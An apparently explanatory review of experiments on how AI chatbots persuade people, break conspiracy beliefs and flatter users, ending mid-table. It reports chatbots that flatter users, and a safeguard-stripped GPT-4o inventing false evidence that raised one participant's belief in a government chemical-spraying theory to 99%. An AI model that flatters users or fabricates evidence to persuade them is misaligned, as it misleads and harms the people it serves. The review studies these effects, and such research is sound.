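Just thinking about something can make a person's attitude toward it more extreme. In a 1973 experiment by Orville Sadler and Abraham Tesser, students heard a recording of a supposed partner who was either likeable or unpleasant. Some then spent time thinking about the partner while others did a distracting task. The students who thought about the partner liked the likeable one more, and the unpleasant one less, than the distracted students did. Tesser proposed that people call up thoughts that fit their initial feeling and reinterpret those that don't.

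Repeating an opinion also strengthens it. Martha Powell and Russell Fazio (1984) gave people a questionnaire in which some issues came up more often than others. Afterwards, people answered questions about an issue faster if they had already given their opinion on it several times. Faster answers mean that the attitude comes to mind more easily, not that it is more certain or extreme. But James Downing, Charles Judd and Markus Brauer (1992) reported that repeatedly expressing an attitude can also make it more extreme. A user who explains the same theory to a chatbot every night gets this repetition whatever the chatbot replies.

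Discussing a belief with people who share it also tends to strengthen it, an effect called group polarization. In a 1970 experiment, David Myers and George Bishop put high-school students into groups with similar racial attitudes to discuss racial issues. The more prejudiced groups became more prejudiced and the less prejudiced groups became less so.

Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review compared two explanations for group polarization. In the first, people see where the rest of the group stands and adjust their position to compare well with the others. In the second, they hear arguments for their side that they hadn't thought of. Isenberg found evidence for both, with larger effects for new arguments. A chatbot could supply new arguments as well as any group can, and perhaps some of the approval too. But a user who knows the chatbot agrees with everybody has less reason to treat its approval as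 a sign of what other people think.

### What agreement should change

These findings predict that people will scrutinize a chatbot's agreement less than its disagreement and return more often to a chatbot that agrees with them. Agreement should mainly make beliefs more certain and more extreme, because someone who is already 70% confident of a claim can become surer of it but can't be converted to it. The likeliest exceptions are people with no settled view, such as a user who mentions an idea in passing and is told that it is brilliant.

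Agreement isn't necessarily the stronger influence, partly because people who already agree may be close to a ceiling. Part of that ceiling comes from the questionnaire, since someone who answers 100 out of 100 can still become more preoccupied with the belief or more willing to act on it. Part of it is real, since someone with no doubts can't become more certain.

People who already hold strong beliefs can still become more convinced. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge report that the people whose attitudes strengthened most tended to be those who started with the strongest views and knew the most about politics. These participants had read arguments on both sides, so the result reflects how they handled mixed evidence more than the effect of hearing only agreement.

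### What the user would have believed anyway

Confirmation bias is usually a reason to expect more influence from a chatbot that agrees. It can also be a reason to expect less. If people already seek out support, dwell on it and repeat it to themselves, many would become more certain without a chatbot, and that growth is no part of its treatment effect. Three invented cases show how far the chatbot's contribution can be from the change we observe:

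| Invented person | Belief at the start | Later belief without the AI | Later belief with the AI | Observed change | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent who hears the AI's case | 30% | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Believer who would have brooded alone | 70% | 85% | 90% | 20 points | 5 points |
| Believer who would have asked a sceptical friend | 70% | 50% | 75% | 5 points | 25 points |

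The brooding believer's confidence rises twice as much as the opponent's, but the AI adds half as many percentage points to the believer's confidence as to the opponent's. In log-odds, the AI's two contributions are nearly equal, at 0.46 for the believer and 0.44 for the opponent. Opponents have little tendency to move towards the AI's position unaided, so the AI probably causes most of their movement towards it, but we can't assume the same for believers.

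The third case shows that a change in confidence can also understate a chatbot's influence. The believer's confidence barely rises, but the chatbot took the place of a friend who would have lowered it. In Wason's experiment, the experimenter told students when they were wrong, and many then corrected themselves. If a chatbot displaces the people who would have corrected its user, it could have a large effect on that user even if their beliefs hardly seem to change.

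How much an agreeing chatbot strengthens a belief depends largely on what it replaces. It adds little if the user would otherwise have spent the time on a forum of people who share the belief, but more if it offers arguments the user would never have thought of or keeps discussing the subject after friends have lost interest.

The choice of control group matters for the same reason. Suppose an experiment compares people who discuss their own belief with an agreeing chatbot to people who discuss a neutral topic with one. Only the first group spends time thinking about the belief, so the treatment effect includes any strengthening that comes from thought alone. That would overstate the chatbot's contribution for users who would have thought about the belief anyway, which presumably includes many who bring one to a chatbot. To isolate the effect of the chatbot's replies, the experiment would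 need a control group whose members spend the same time thinking or writing about their belief on their own.

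## Experiments in which an AI argues against participants' views

In the largest experiments, people who initially disagree with an AI move towards its position on average, often further than people who already leaned that way. This suggests that they barely resist, though opponents also have more room to move, and people who volunteer for such experiments may be unusually willing to listen. Other findings suggest some resistance. An AI has less effect on beliefs that matter a lot to people, and many people dislike the idea of a machine trying to persuade them.

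### How far opponents moved

Conspiracy theories provide the clearest test because researchers can select only participants who disagree with the AI at the start. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described a theory they found compelling and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory in one sentence, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone who rated it below 50.

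The treatment group then discussed the theory with the AI for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The AI had each participant's evidence for the theory and was instructed to talk them out of it. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The control group talked to the AI about something else, such as firefighters or whether they preferred dogs or cats.

In the first of the two main experiments, belief fell by 21% in the treatment group and 1% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the scale. In the second, it fell by 19% and 3%, a difference of 12.3 points. By the end of the first experiment, 27% of the treatment group rated their theory below 50, compared with 2% of the control group.

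Many psychologists had argued that conspiracy theories satisfy needs, such as a desire for certainty or control, which would make evidence almost useless against them. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier debunking had failed because it was too general. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people may believe the same theory for different reasons. The AI could respond to the evidence each person had given.

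In the 2025 political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants who initially disagreed with the AI's position moved an average of 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants. If 40% of participants had initially disagreed, the rest would have moved an average of 5.5 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive an AI designed purely to persuade could be. They used a statistical model to predict the effect of each combination of AI model, training, instructions and personal information, then selected the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. Those conversations moved participants by 15.9 points overall, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1. The 26.1 figure comes from a few hundred people at most, so it is much less certain than the 15.2 figure.

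Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters, on ten UK policy stances that the debaters had picked as the ones they could argue most persuasively. The AI moved participants by 13.9 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the debaters and 4.7 for ordinary members of the public. Among participants who had opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

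### Drift that looks like persuasion

Participants who oppose a claim can seem to move toward it even when nobody has persuaded them, because of regression to the mean. People's ratings vary from one measurement to the next, so an unusually low rating is partly due to chance, and the next one will probably be higher.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone in an experiment has a settled view of 50 out of 100, but that on any given day half of them put the slider at 40 and half at 60. The researcher calls those who start at 40 opponents and those who start at 60 supporters. On the second rating, each group again splits evenly between 40 and 60, so both average 50. Now suppose that the AI raises everyone's second rating by eight points:

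| Invented group | First rating | Second rating without the AI | Second rating with the AI | Observed change | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Opponents" | 40 | 50 | 58 | +18 | +8 |
| "Supporters" | 60 | 50 | 58 | −2 | +8 |

The AI had the same effect on participants who opposed its position and those who supported it, even though the observed changes were toward that position among opponents and slightly away from it among supporters.

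In a Canadian experiment, which candidate an AI argued for probably made little difference to how likely Mark Carney's supporters said they were to vote. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, in which an AI argued for either Carney or Pierre Poilievre before the 2025 federal election. After talking to a pro-Carney AI, Carney supporters who had started below 100% said they were 5.4 points likelier to vote. Those who had started at 100%, and so could not go higher, said they were 1.2 points less likely. These changes are weak evidence that the AI mobilized the waverers and irritated the committed, because Carney supporters who heard the case for Carney differed by only 0.5 points from those who heard the case for Poilievre, and that difference could easily have been chance.

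Comparing opponents who talked to the AI with opponents who didn't removes the effect of regression to the mean. Costello and colleagues selected people with high ratings, so we should expect some decline without any persuasion. The control group's ratings fell by only 1% to 3%, so regression to the mean can explain little of the 20% drop. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured effects against a control group and adjusted for initial attitudes, so regression to the mean shouldn't explain their 15.2 points either.

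The 48% figure is harder to interpret because some opponents would have crossed the midpoint anyway. An opponent who started at 45 needed to move only six points to cross it. The difference between AI and human persuaders is more reliable, because opponents in both groups were equally likely to change their views without being persuaded.

Even a good control group can't make up for a lack of firm opponents among the participants. In the invented example, the treatment effect of eight points is correct, but it doesn't measure the AI's effect on people firmly against its position, because none took part. If researchers count some undecided people as opponents, the results may overstate how easily an AI can move the actual opponents.

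### Room to move

A control group doesn't remove ceiling effects. If one person rates their agreement with a stance at 25 out of 100, another rates theirs at 75, and an AI moves each a fifth of the way to full agreement, the opponent gains 15 points and the supporter gains 5. The opponent's gain would be larger because they had more room to move, which wouldn't show that opposition makes people easier to persuade.

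The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show how prior agreement complicates comparisons. Among participants at the 25th percentile of prior agreement with the stance, the AI moved people 8.7 points further than human persuaders did. At the 75th percentile, it moved them 3.7 points further. These figures measure the AI's advantage over humans, not its total effect. The researchers say the difference may partly reflect how little room people had to move if they already agreed. For illustration, if the two percentiles were ratings of 30 and 70 out of 100, the first group would have 2.3 times as much room to move as the second, which is close to the 2.4-fold difference in the AI's advantage.

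Opponents may also have heard fewer of the arguments for the AI's position, and so learn more from them. The AI's advantage over humans was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, versus 5.4 among those who knew more). If novelty matters enough, opponents could resist the AI and still move further than supporters, who have already heard the arguments.

People in the middle are a better comparison group for firm opponents of the AI's position. Costello and colleagues could compare participants who only leaned towards a conspiracy theory with those who were certain of it. The AI's effect varied with initial belief in a U-shaped pattern, whereas strong motivated resistance should make the effect shrink steadily as belief gets stronger.

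### Beliefs and behaviour that were harder to change

How much people care about a belief may matter more than how strongly they hold it. Costello and colleagues found that the AI had less effect on participants who rated the conspiracy theory as more important to their understanding of the world. Among those who gave the highest importance rating, the AI reduced belief by 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4), less than half the average effect in either experiment. One possible explanation is that people defend the beliefs that matter to them, but people who care about a theory may also know more counter-arguments.

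The AI also had less effect on people who distrusted AI or institutions. But when the researchers used a statistical method to divide participants into groups with different characteristics, they estimated that the AI reduced belief in every group, by 6.6 to 20.5 points.

For voting, prior attitudes worked in the opposite direction. In the US experiment by Lin and colleagues, an AI argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The AI mostly changed candidate preferences among people who supported the other candidate, but it mostly changed the intention to vote among people who already agreed with it:

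| Participants | Change in stated likelihood of voting after a pro-Harris AI | Change after a pro-Trump AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harris supporters | +2.4 points | +0.4 points |
| Trump supporters | +0.2 points | +2.6 points |

The two small changes could easily be due to chance. The other two would probably have been larger if so many people hadn't already said they were certain to vote. Among Trump supporters who hadn't said this, those who talked to a pro-Trump AI ended up 4.0 points more likely to vote than those who talked to a pro-Harris AI. The corresponding difference among Harris supporters was 5.2 points.

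When Lin and colleagues asked people whom they would vote for if the election were held that day, they found no clear difference between the AI's effect on opponents and on supporters of the candidate it promoted. A pro-Harris AI increased the share of participants choosing Harris by 2.1 points, and a pro-Trump AI increased the share choosing Trump by 1.4 points. The researchers suggest that the AI won votes from opponents by changing their preferences and from supporters by making them more likely to vote. The AI would therefore appear to influence mainly opponents if researchers measured only preferences, and mainly supporters if they measured only intended turnout.

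However, the AI had different instructions for supporters and opponents, so some of these differences could be due to its tactics. The experiment also compared two AIs that pushed in opposite directions, instead of comparing each with a neutral conversation, so the gap between the two groups combines both effects. In Canada, for example, people who heard the case for Carney were 8.4 points more likely to choose him than people who heard the case for Poilievre, but only 5.0 points more likely to choose him than they had been before.

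An AI can also persuade people to donate money. In the final experiment of their 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. Presumably few participants opposed the charity, so the experiment doesn't show whether an AI can get opponents to act.

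### Facts and the chance to argue back

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the AI one of eight persuasion strategies. The best was to present a lot of facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Two more tactful strategies did worse than that simple instruction, although we might expect tact to work best if people resist unwelcome conclusions. One was deep canvassing, in which the persuader first asks about the other person's views and listens. The other was moral reframing, in which the persuader ties the argument to the other person's values.

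Across the strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues see this as evidence against theories in which people's identities make them immune to facts. They add that AI may be especially bad at the psychological strategies, perhaps because people think it lacks empathy. The same strategies could therefore work better when humans use them.

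In the Canadian election experiment, Lin and colleagues found that a pro-Poilievre AI raised the share of people choosing him by 7.2 points when it could use facts and evidence, but by only 2.5 when it was told to avoid them. They found no such difference for the pro-Carney AI.

The number of claims may matter partly because it leaves people less time to object. In the 2026 experiments, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI write at the debaters' length and speed. Its factual claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, and its effect fell by 4.2 points, which left it no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The drop may have come from people having more time to think of counter-arguments or from the messages containing less information,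 and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Participants were poor at spotting false claims. Those who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were barely more likely to think that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of .05), and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. This casts some doubt on the idea that people protect their beliefs by scrutinizing unwelcome arguments closely, although the figures include supporters as well as opponents of the position being argued. Opponents could also reject a false claim without noticing that it was false.

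### How long the changes lasted

Some people might give in during a conversation and return to their old view once they have had time to think. The follow-ups give very different answers on how much of the change survives:

| Experiment | When researchers asked again | How much of the effect remained |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories | 10 days and 2 months | No detectable decline |
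| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), political issues | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), political issues | 5 to 10 months | About 14% (from 12.9 points to 1.9) |

About 14% of participants in the conspiracy experiment didn't complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect at follow-up would still have been 12.7 points.

The longer gap may explain some of the difference between the two political follow-ups, but not why the effects on conspiracy beliefs lasted better. Perhaps the AI told believers something specific, such as an ordinary explanation for a piece of evidence, and they kept accepting it. Views on taxes or immigration depend on many considerations, and people keep hearing about these issues in the news. The political figures also combine opponents with supporters, so we can't tell whether opponents were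 especially likely to revert.

Human persuaders' effects faded at least as much, from 7.3 points to 0.4, which Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer distinguish from zero. The AI's effects did not fade faster than those of the slower human persuaders, though we might expect them to if the AI had succeeded merely by giving people no time to object.

### Willing participants

The control groups in these experiments are also volunteers, so comparing them with the participants who talked to the AI can accurately measure its effect on volunteers and still be wrong about its effect on everybody else. Costello and colleagues note that they don't know whether their AI would work on people active in conspiracy groups, or on believers who would never take part in a survey.

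In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues lost only 1.7% to 3.5% of participants after assigning them to a group, and their main results barely changed when they assumed that the dropouts hadn't changed their views. Opponents quitting therefore can't explain the large average effects. But participants were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues concede that people may not be willing to have long, fact-filled political discussions with an AI outside a survey.

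Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, make this criticism of the field as a whole. They add that how people feel about a campaign matters, as well as whether it changes their minds.

Participants might also report a change of mind only because they think the researchers want one. A control group that chats about an unrelated topic, such as firefighters, doesn't solve this problem, because its members feel no pressure to report a new opinion on, say, the moon landings. The follow-ups offer some reassurance, since participants would be unlikely to keep misreporting their views for months.

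About 1.2% of the participants in the conspiracy experiments named a conspiracy that had actually happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control programme. The AI had the same instructions to argue against these, but Costello and colleagues found no sign that these participants' belief fell. This is further evidence that people were not just trying to please the researchers, because then they should have given up true beliefs as readily as false ones. But there were only about two dozen of these participants, and the AI may have argued less convincingly against something true.

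### Resentment towards persuasive machines

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch studied how people feel about AI persuasion by asking 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to imagine that a campaign wanted to talk to them about an issue they considered important. They randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade them, and whether it would use a human or a chatbot.

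People in both countries found the campaign meant to persuade them less acceptable and less beneficial, felt that it threatened their freedom more, trusted the organization behind it less, and were more inclined to avoid future campaigns. They also rated chatbots worse than human campaigners on all five measures. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think reactance explains the objections to persuasion. They think the objections to chatbots have more to do with a belief that machines shouldn't be doing this job, which people could hold even about a chatbot that only provided information.

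People had these reactions to a description rather than a conversation. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI, so any dislike of AI was less likely to reduce persuasion. But Costello and colleagues told participants they were talking to an AI, and it still weakened their beliefs substantially. Disapproval of persuasive AI in general may therefore do little to protect people once they are talking to one.

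A chatbot's wording can cause reactance too. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to imagine planning something unwise, such as eating a burger and fries or watering the garden with a hose. A chatbot then objected in one of three styles. The direct version told them what not to do and what to do instead. The polite version asked whether they had considered an alternative. The third version expressed disapproval as if by accident, then corrected itself.

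The direct chatbot provoked the most resistance and left people with the weakest intentions to follow its advice. The polite one made people feel less angry and less as if their freedom was threatened. It was generally the most persuasive, but people found it dull. The chatbot with the slips was more persuasive than the direct one and more engaging than the polite one, though it caused some reactance.

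All three chatbots opposed what the participant was planning to do, so disagreement alone can't explain why the direct one did worst. The plans were imaginary. Cox and colleagues also had no group that received no advice, so we can't tell whether the direct chatbot made people more determined to have the burger or just failed to dissuade them. The direct chatbot also gave orders without reasons. The AIs in the persuasion experiments offered facts and answered objections, which may be why they could contradict people without provoking the same reaction.

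## Experiments in which an AI supports participants' leanings

People like an AI better when it agrees with them, and they usually end up more convinced of their view than people whose AI disagreed. Most experiments compare only those two groups, so part of the gap may come from the disagreeing AI lowering people's confidence. In the fairest comparison so far, an AI moved undecided people about as far towards a belief as away from it.

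### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people in the United States to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with an AI over eight rounds. They randomly assigned each person to either an AI that endorsed what the person had done or one that disapproved of it. The first AI endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots do.

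Afterwards, people who had talked to the endorsing AI rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the others did. They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing.

The effects were larger in two experiments where 1,605 people imagined being in a quarrel and read one reply. The quarrels came from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the person in the participant's position to be in the wrong. Readers of an endorsing reply rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right in one experiment and 1.53 in the other. Perhaps people are easier to sway about an imagined quarrel because they have no memories of it to weigh against the reply.

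Cheng and colleagues also analyzed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of the participants who had received disapproval from the AI, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, although participants presumably never sent the letters.

Participants trusted the endorsing AI more, rating its competence and integrity 6% to 9% higher, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They often called it objective or fair, even when it had only echoed their own view. In one of the imagined quarrels, people who thought a human had written the reply trusted it more than those who thought an AI had, but the reply influenced both groups equally.

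The main weakness of these experiments is that Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group. Their figures imply that in the live conversations, people's average rating of how much they were in the right was about 5.2 after the AI endorsed them and 4.2 after it disapproved. If the average would have been 4.2 without any AI, endorsement accounts for the whole difference, but if it would have been 5.2, the endorsing AI had no effect and the disapproving one made people doubt themselves.

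The choice of conflicts matters too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint with the same title that they asked for ambiguous conflicts so that people's judgments would have room to change, and for fairly minor ones to avoid distressing anyone. Someone who is certain that a relative has betrayed them might react differently to either AI.

### Neutral and challenging chatbots

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 people. They compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking a side. Language models tend to validate users even when not instructed to, so a second processing step removed any validation from the neutral AI's replies. Two of the studies also included a challenging AI that questioned people's views.

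The longest study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants, some of whom used no AI. The others had 12 conversations with one of the three AIs about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Ibrahim and colleagues chose situations where the user was considering something that might be unwise, so that uncritical support could do harm.

People who used the sycophantic AI were more certain of their views than people who used the challenging one, but no more certain than people who used the neutral one. This suggests that criticism may produce much of the difference in certainty when researchers compare an agreeing AI with a critical one.

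An additional experiment with 1,099 people had a similar result. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to a sycophantic AI didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had talked to a neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so we can't conclude that the effect they found on apologies would also disappear. A neutral AI is also an imperfect baseline, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as mild endorsement. If Ibrahim and colleagues' participants did too, both of their groups received some support.

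Participants' certainty also did not rise over the three weeks, but this is weak evidence against delusional spirals. Participants chose from a list of 16 topics, so few of them would have spent all 12 conversations on one belief, and the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations. In the crisis conversations, users typically return to the same idea repeatedly.

People who used the sycophantic AI reported stronger intentions to follow its advice than people in either of the other AI groups, and its advice was more self-focused. A chatbot may therefore affect someone's actions without making them surer of their opinion.

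A sycophantic AI may also affect whom people talk to next. In another of the studies, 592 people discussed a personal problem with an AI and then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. After talking to the sycophantic AI, people expected to need more effort to make themselves understood, and felt more strongly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, that they had already talked about the problem enough. In the three-week study, the sycophantic AI came 0.37 points closer than the neutral one, on a seven-point scale, to matching friends and family as a source of advice.

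These small effects matter if friends and family are the ones who would have objected to the user's plan. But over the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic AI spent as much time with others as people who used the neutral one, although they found that time slightly less satisfying.

### Agreement about politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 people in total, that tested the effects of a chatbot agreeing with participants on contested political issues. Participants rated their position on an issue and their certainty about it before and after a short conversation with the chatbot. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in detail in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*.

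The first experiment was about gun control and had 1,083 participants. One group talked to GPT-4o with no special instructions, one to a version told to validate their views, and one to a version told to question them. The control group talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and had 1,019 participants, who discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare.

The validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also enjoyed it more and thought it was unbiased, but they thought the disagreeable chatbot was highly biased. Both chatbots had instructions to take a side, so people seem to have noticed bias mainly when it went against them.

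Accounts of the disagreeable chatbot's effect differ. The abstract of the September 2025 preprint reports that it made people's views less extreme and less certain, but doesn't specify whether that is relative to the control group or to people's own first ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, summarize the same research as finding that standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes and that chatbots instructed to agree or disagree only sometimes did.

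Regression to the mean could make a disagreeable chatbot appear to reduce extremity even if it had no effect, and make a validating chatbot appear weaker than it was. Comparing each group with people who chatted about pets avoids both problems.

An experiment that reports only changes in extremity can also miss persuasion. If an AI moves someone from 60 to 40 on a 100-point scale, they have changed sides, but their attitude is just as far from the middle as before.

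Rathje and colleagues also found that validating chatbots led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a similar effect after three weeks and found no clear difference between the sycophantic AI and the neutral one. The effect might fade or depend on what researchers compare the sycophantic AI with.

### Facts and validation

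A validating chatbot usually both tells people that their view is reasonable and supplies facts to support it. In the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, 1,183 people talked to a validating or disagreeable version of GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Some of these chatbots provided facts about the issue, while others only agreed or disagreed.

The one-sided facts mostly explained why people became more extreme and more certain, while validation mostly explained why they enjoyed the conversation. This fits Isenberg's review of group polarization, in which new arguments had larger effects than learning other people's positions. It also fits the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that AI persuades best when it offers many facts.

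Validation could still increase a chatbot's influence by bringing people back for more one-sided facts. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, then pick the one they would most like to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

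Facts and validation are harder to separate when a belief is about the user than when it is about gun control, where praising someone gives them no information about whether gun laws save lives. If someone wonders whether they behaved well in a quarrel, or whether their physics theory is a breakthrough, a chatbot that says "you were right" or "this is brilliant" is answering the question. Praise might therefore change these beliefs more than opinions on public policy, although no experiment here compares the two directly.

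### Agreeable chatbots that made choices less extreme

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether an ordinary chatbot's agreeableness distorts decisions. Their 1,500 participants each completed ten tasks from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting the stock market and deciding how much to give to another person. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then made their decision after talking to a standard chatbot, a more sycophantic one or no chatbot.

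For each task, Conlon and Schwardmann calculated

*P* = average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down.

A chatbot polarizes choices if *P* is larger among people who used it than among people who didn't. Suppose that without a chatbot, people leaning towards generosity give $4 and people leaning the other way give $1, so *P* is $3. If they give $3.50 and $1.50 with the chatbot, *P* is $2, so the chatbot has brought the two groups closer together.

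The standard chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument favoured the user's leaning. Yet it reduced *P* by 0.22 standard deviations on average. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the chatbot to polarize choices.

The more sycophantic version raised the 29-point difference to 59. It brought the two groups closer together, but less than the standard version did, so sycophancy pushed people towards their initial leanings. Even so, the more sycophantic version left them no further apart than people who had used no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think useful information in the conversations outweighed the one-sidedness. On tasks with a right answer, the standard chatbot made people more accurate.

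The chatbot also made people more confident that they had chosen well, even as it moved them away from their first inclination. A researcher who measured only confidence might therefore conclude that it had entrenched people's views, the opposite of what their choices showed.

Participants had formed these leanings only minutes earlier, about unfamiliar tasks, so they had little reason to defend them. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can be sycophantic without pushing people further toward what they already favour.

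Participants also enjoyed the extra-sycophantic chatbot less than the standard one and found it less useful. The standard chatbot was already agreeable, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the preference for agreement in other experiments. In Naveed and Fain (2026), *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people likewise rated chatbots told to be sycophantic no higher than a standard one. They found an AI that put accuracy ahead of agreement less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others.

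Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. They found no significant difference between versions in how often people changed their opinions. But people who talked to the accuracy-focused version were more likely to lose confidence than people who talked to the standard one. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed modest effects on opinion.

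A larger experiment also found that whether a chatbot agreed or disagreed with people made no detectable difference to how extreme their own positions were afterwards. In Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue they cared about and described their position. They then had up to four exchanges with a chatbot that agreed or disagreed with them and presented itself as a supporter of either party.

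Participants who heard agreement from a chatbot presented as a supporter of the other party felt 4.3 points warmer towards that party than those who heard it from their own side. The effect had disappeared a month later.

Two features of this experiment probably made opinions hard to move. People rated their agreement with a summary of their own position, so many probably started near the top of the scale and had little room to become more extreme. They had also picked an issue that mattered to them, and in the earlier conspiracy experiments, AI had less effect on people who cared more about their theory.

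### The same theory argued both ways

Comparing support with opposition requires participants who have equal room to move in either direction. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The team includes the three researchers who ran the 2024 debunking experiments.

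Each participant named a theory and gave reasons for both believing and doubting it. An AI summarized the theory in one sentence, and the participant rated how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them an AI that argued either for or against the theory, and allowed the AI to invent evidence in both cases.

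In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o from which the nonprofit FAR.AI had removed almost all safeguards. Average belief started at 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it. After adjustment for starting beliefs, the difference between the two effects was 1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.0 to 4.0. The result is consistent with a small advantage for either side, but it is strong evidence against a large one.

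This conclusion holds in log-odds as well as in percentage points. Moving from 55% to 68.6% is a change of about 0.58 in log-odds, and moving from 55% to 42.9% is a change of about 0.49. The choice of scale can matter more when one person starts near certainty and another does not, but both of these changes start from 55%. The log-odds figures are rough because they come from average ratings rather than each person's own.

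People nevertheless preferred the AI that argued for the theory. They rated its arguments stronger (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the debunking AI) and said it gave them more new information. They also found it more collaborative, by 0.42 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Costello and colleagues suggest this was because people had named theories they found partly credible, so the debunking AI had to challenge their judgment while the other affirmed it. Across all four experiments combined, however, the debunking AI received better ratings, and the researchers don't explain the discrepancy.

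Participants considered the two AIs about equally unbiased. In the political experiments, by contrast, people saw bias in a chatbot that disagreed with them. Perhaps people see an AI as biased only when it contradicts something they firmly believe.

### Large shifts

The average shifts were similar, but 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor. Smaller shifts were more common when the AI argued for the theory. Costello and colleagues interpret this to mean that the AI persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, but persuaded fewer to abandon one more or less completely.

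Part of the gap may be a ceiling effect. A belief could rise by 40 points only if it started at 60 or below, and fall by 40 only if it started at 40 or above. Because the average starting belief was 55, more people had room for a large fall than for a large rise.

Some participants' confidence rose sharply. In the second experiment, one participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o agreed and supplied false evidence. The participant's messages went from tentative concern to a call to stand up to people in power, and their confidence reached 99%.

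People also varied in how easily an AI could move them in either direction. Costello and colleagues estimated how far apart each person's belief in a theory would be after hearing the case for it and after hearing the case against it. This gap averaged 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable quarter. People who trusted AI more moved further, while frequent users of AI moved less. Heavy use may therefore not by itself make people more persuadable, although heavy users who trust AI could still be at risk.

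### Requiring accurate claims

The second experiment repeated the first with the standard version of GPT-4o, whose safeguards made little difference. In the third, Costello and colleagues told the same model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In the fourth, they tested newer models and again allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the change in belief, in points.

| AI | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against the theory |
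|---|---|---|
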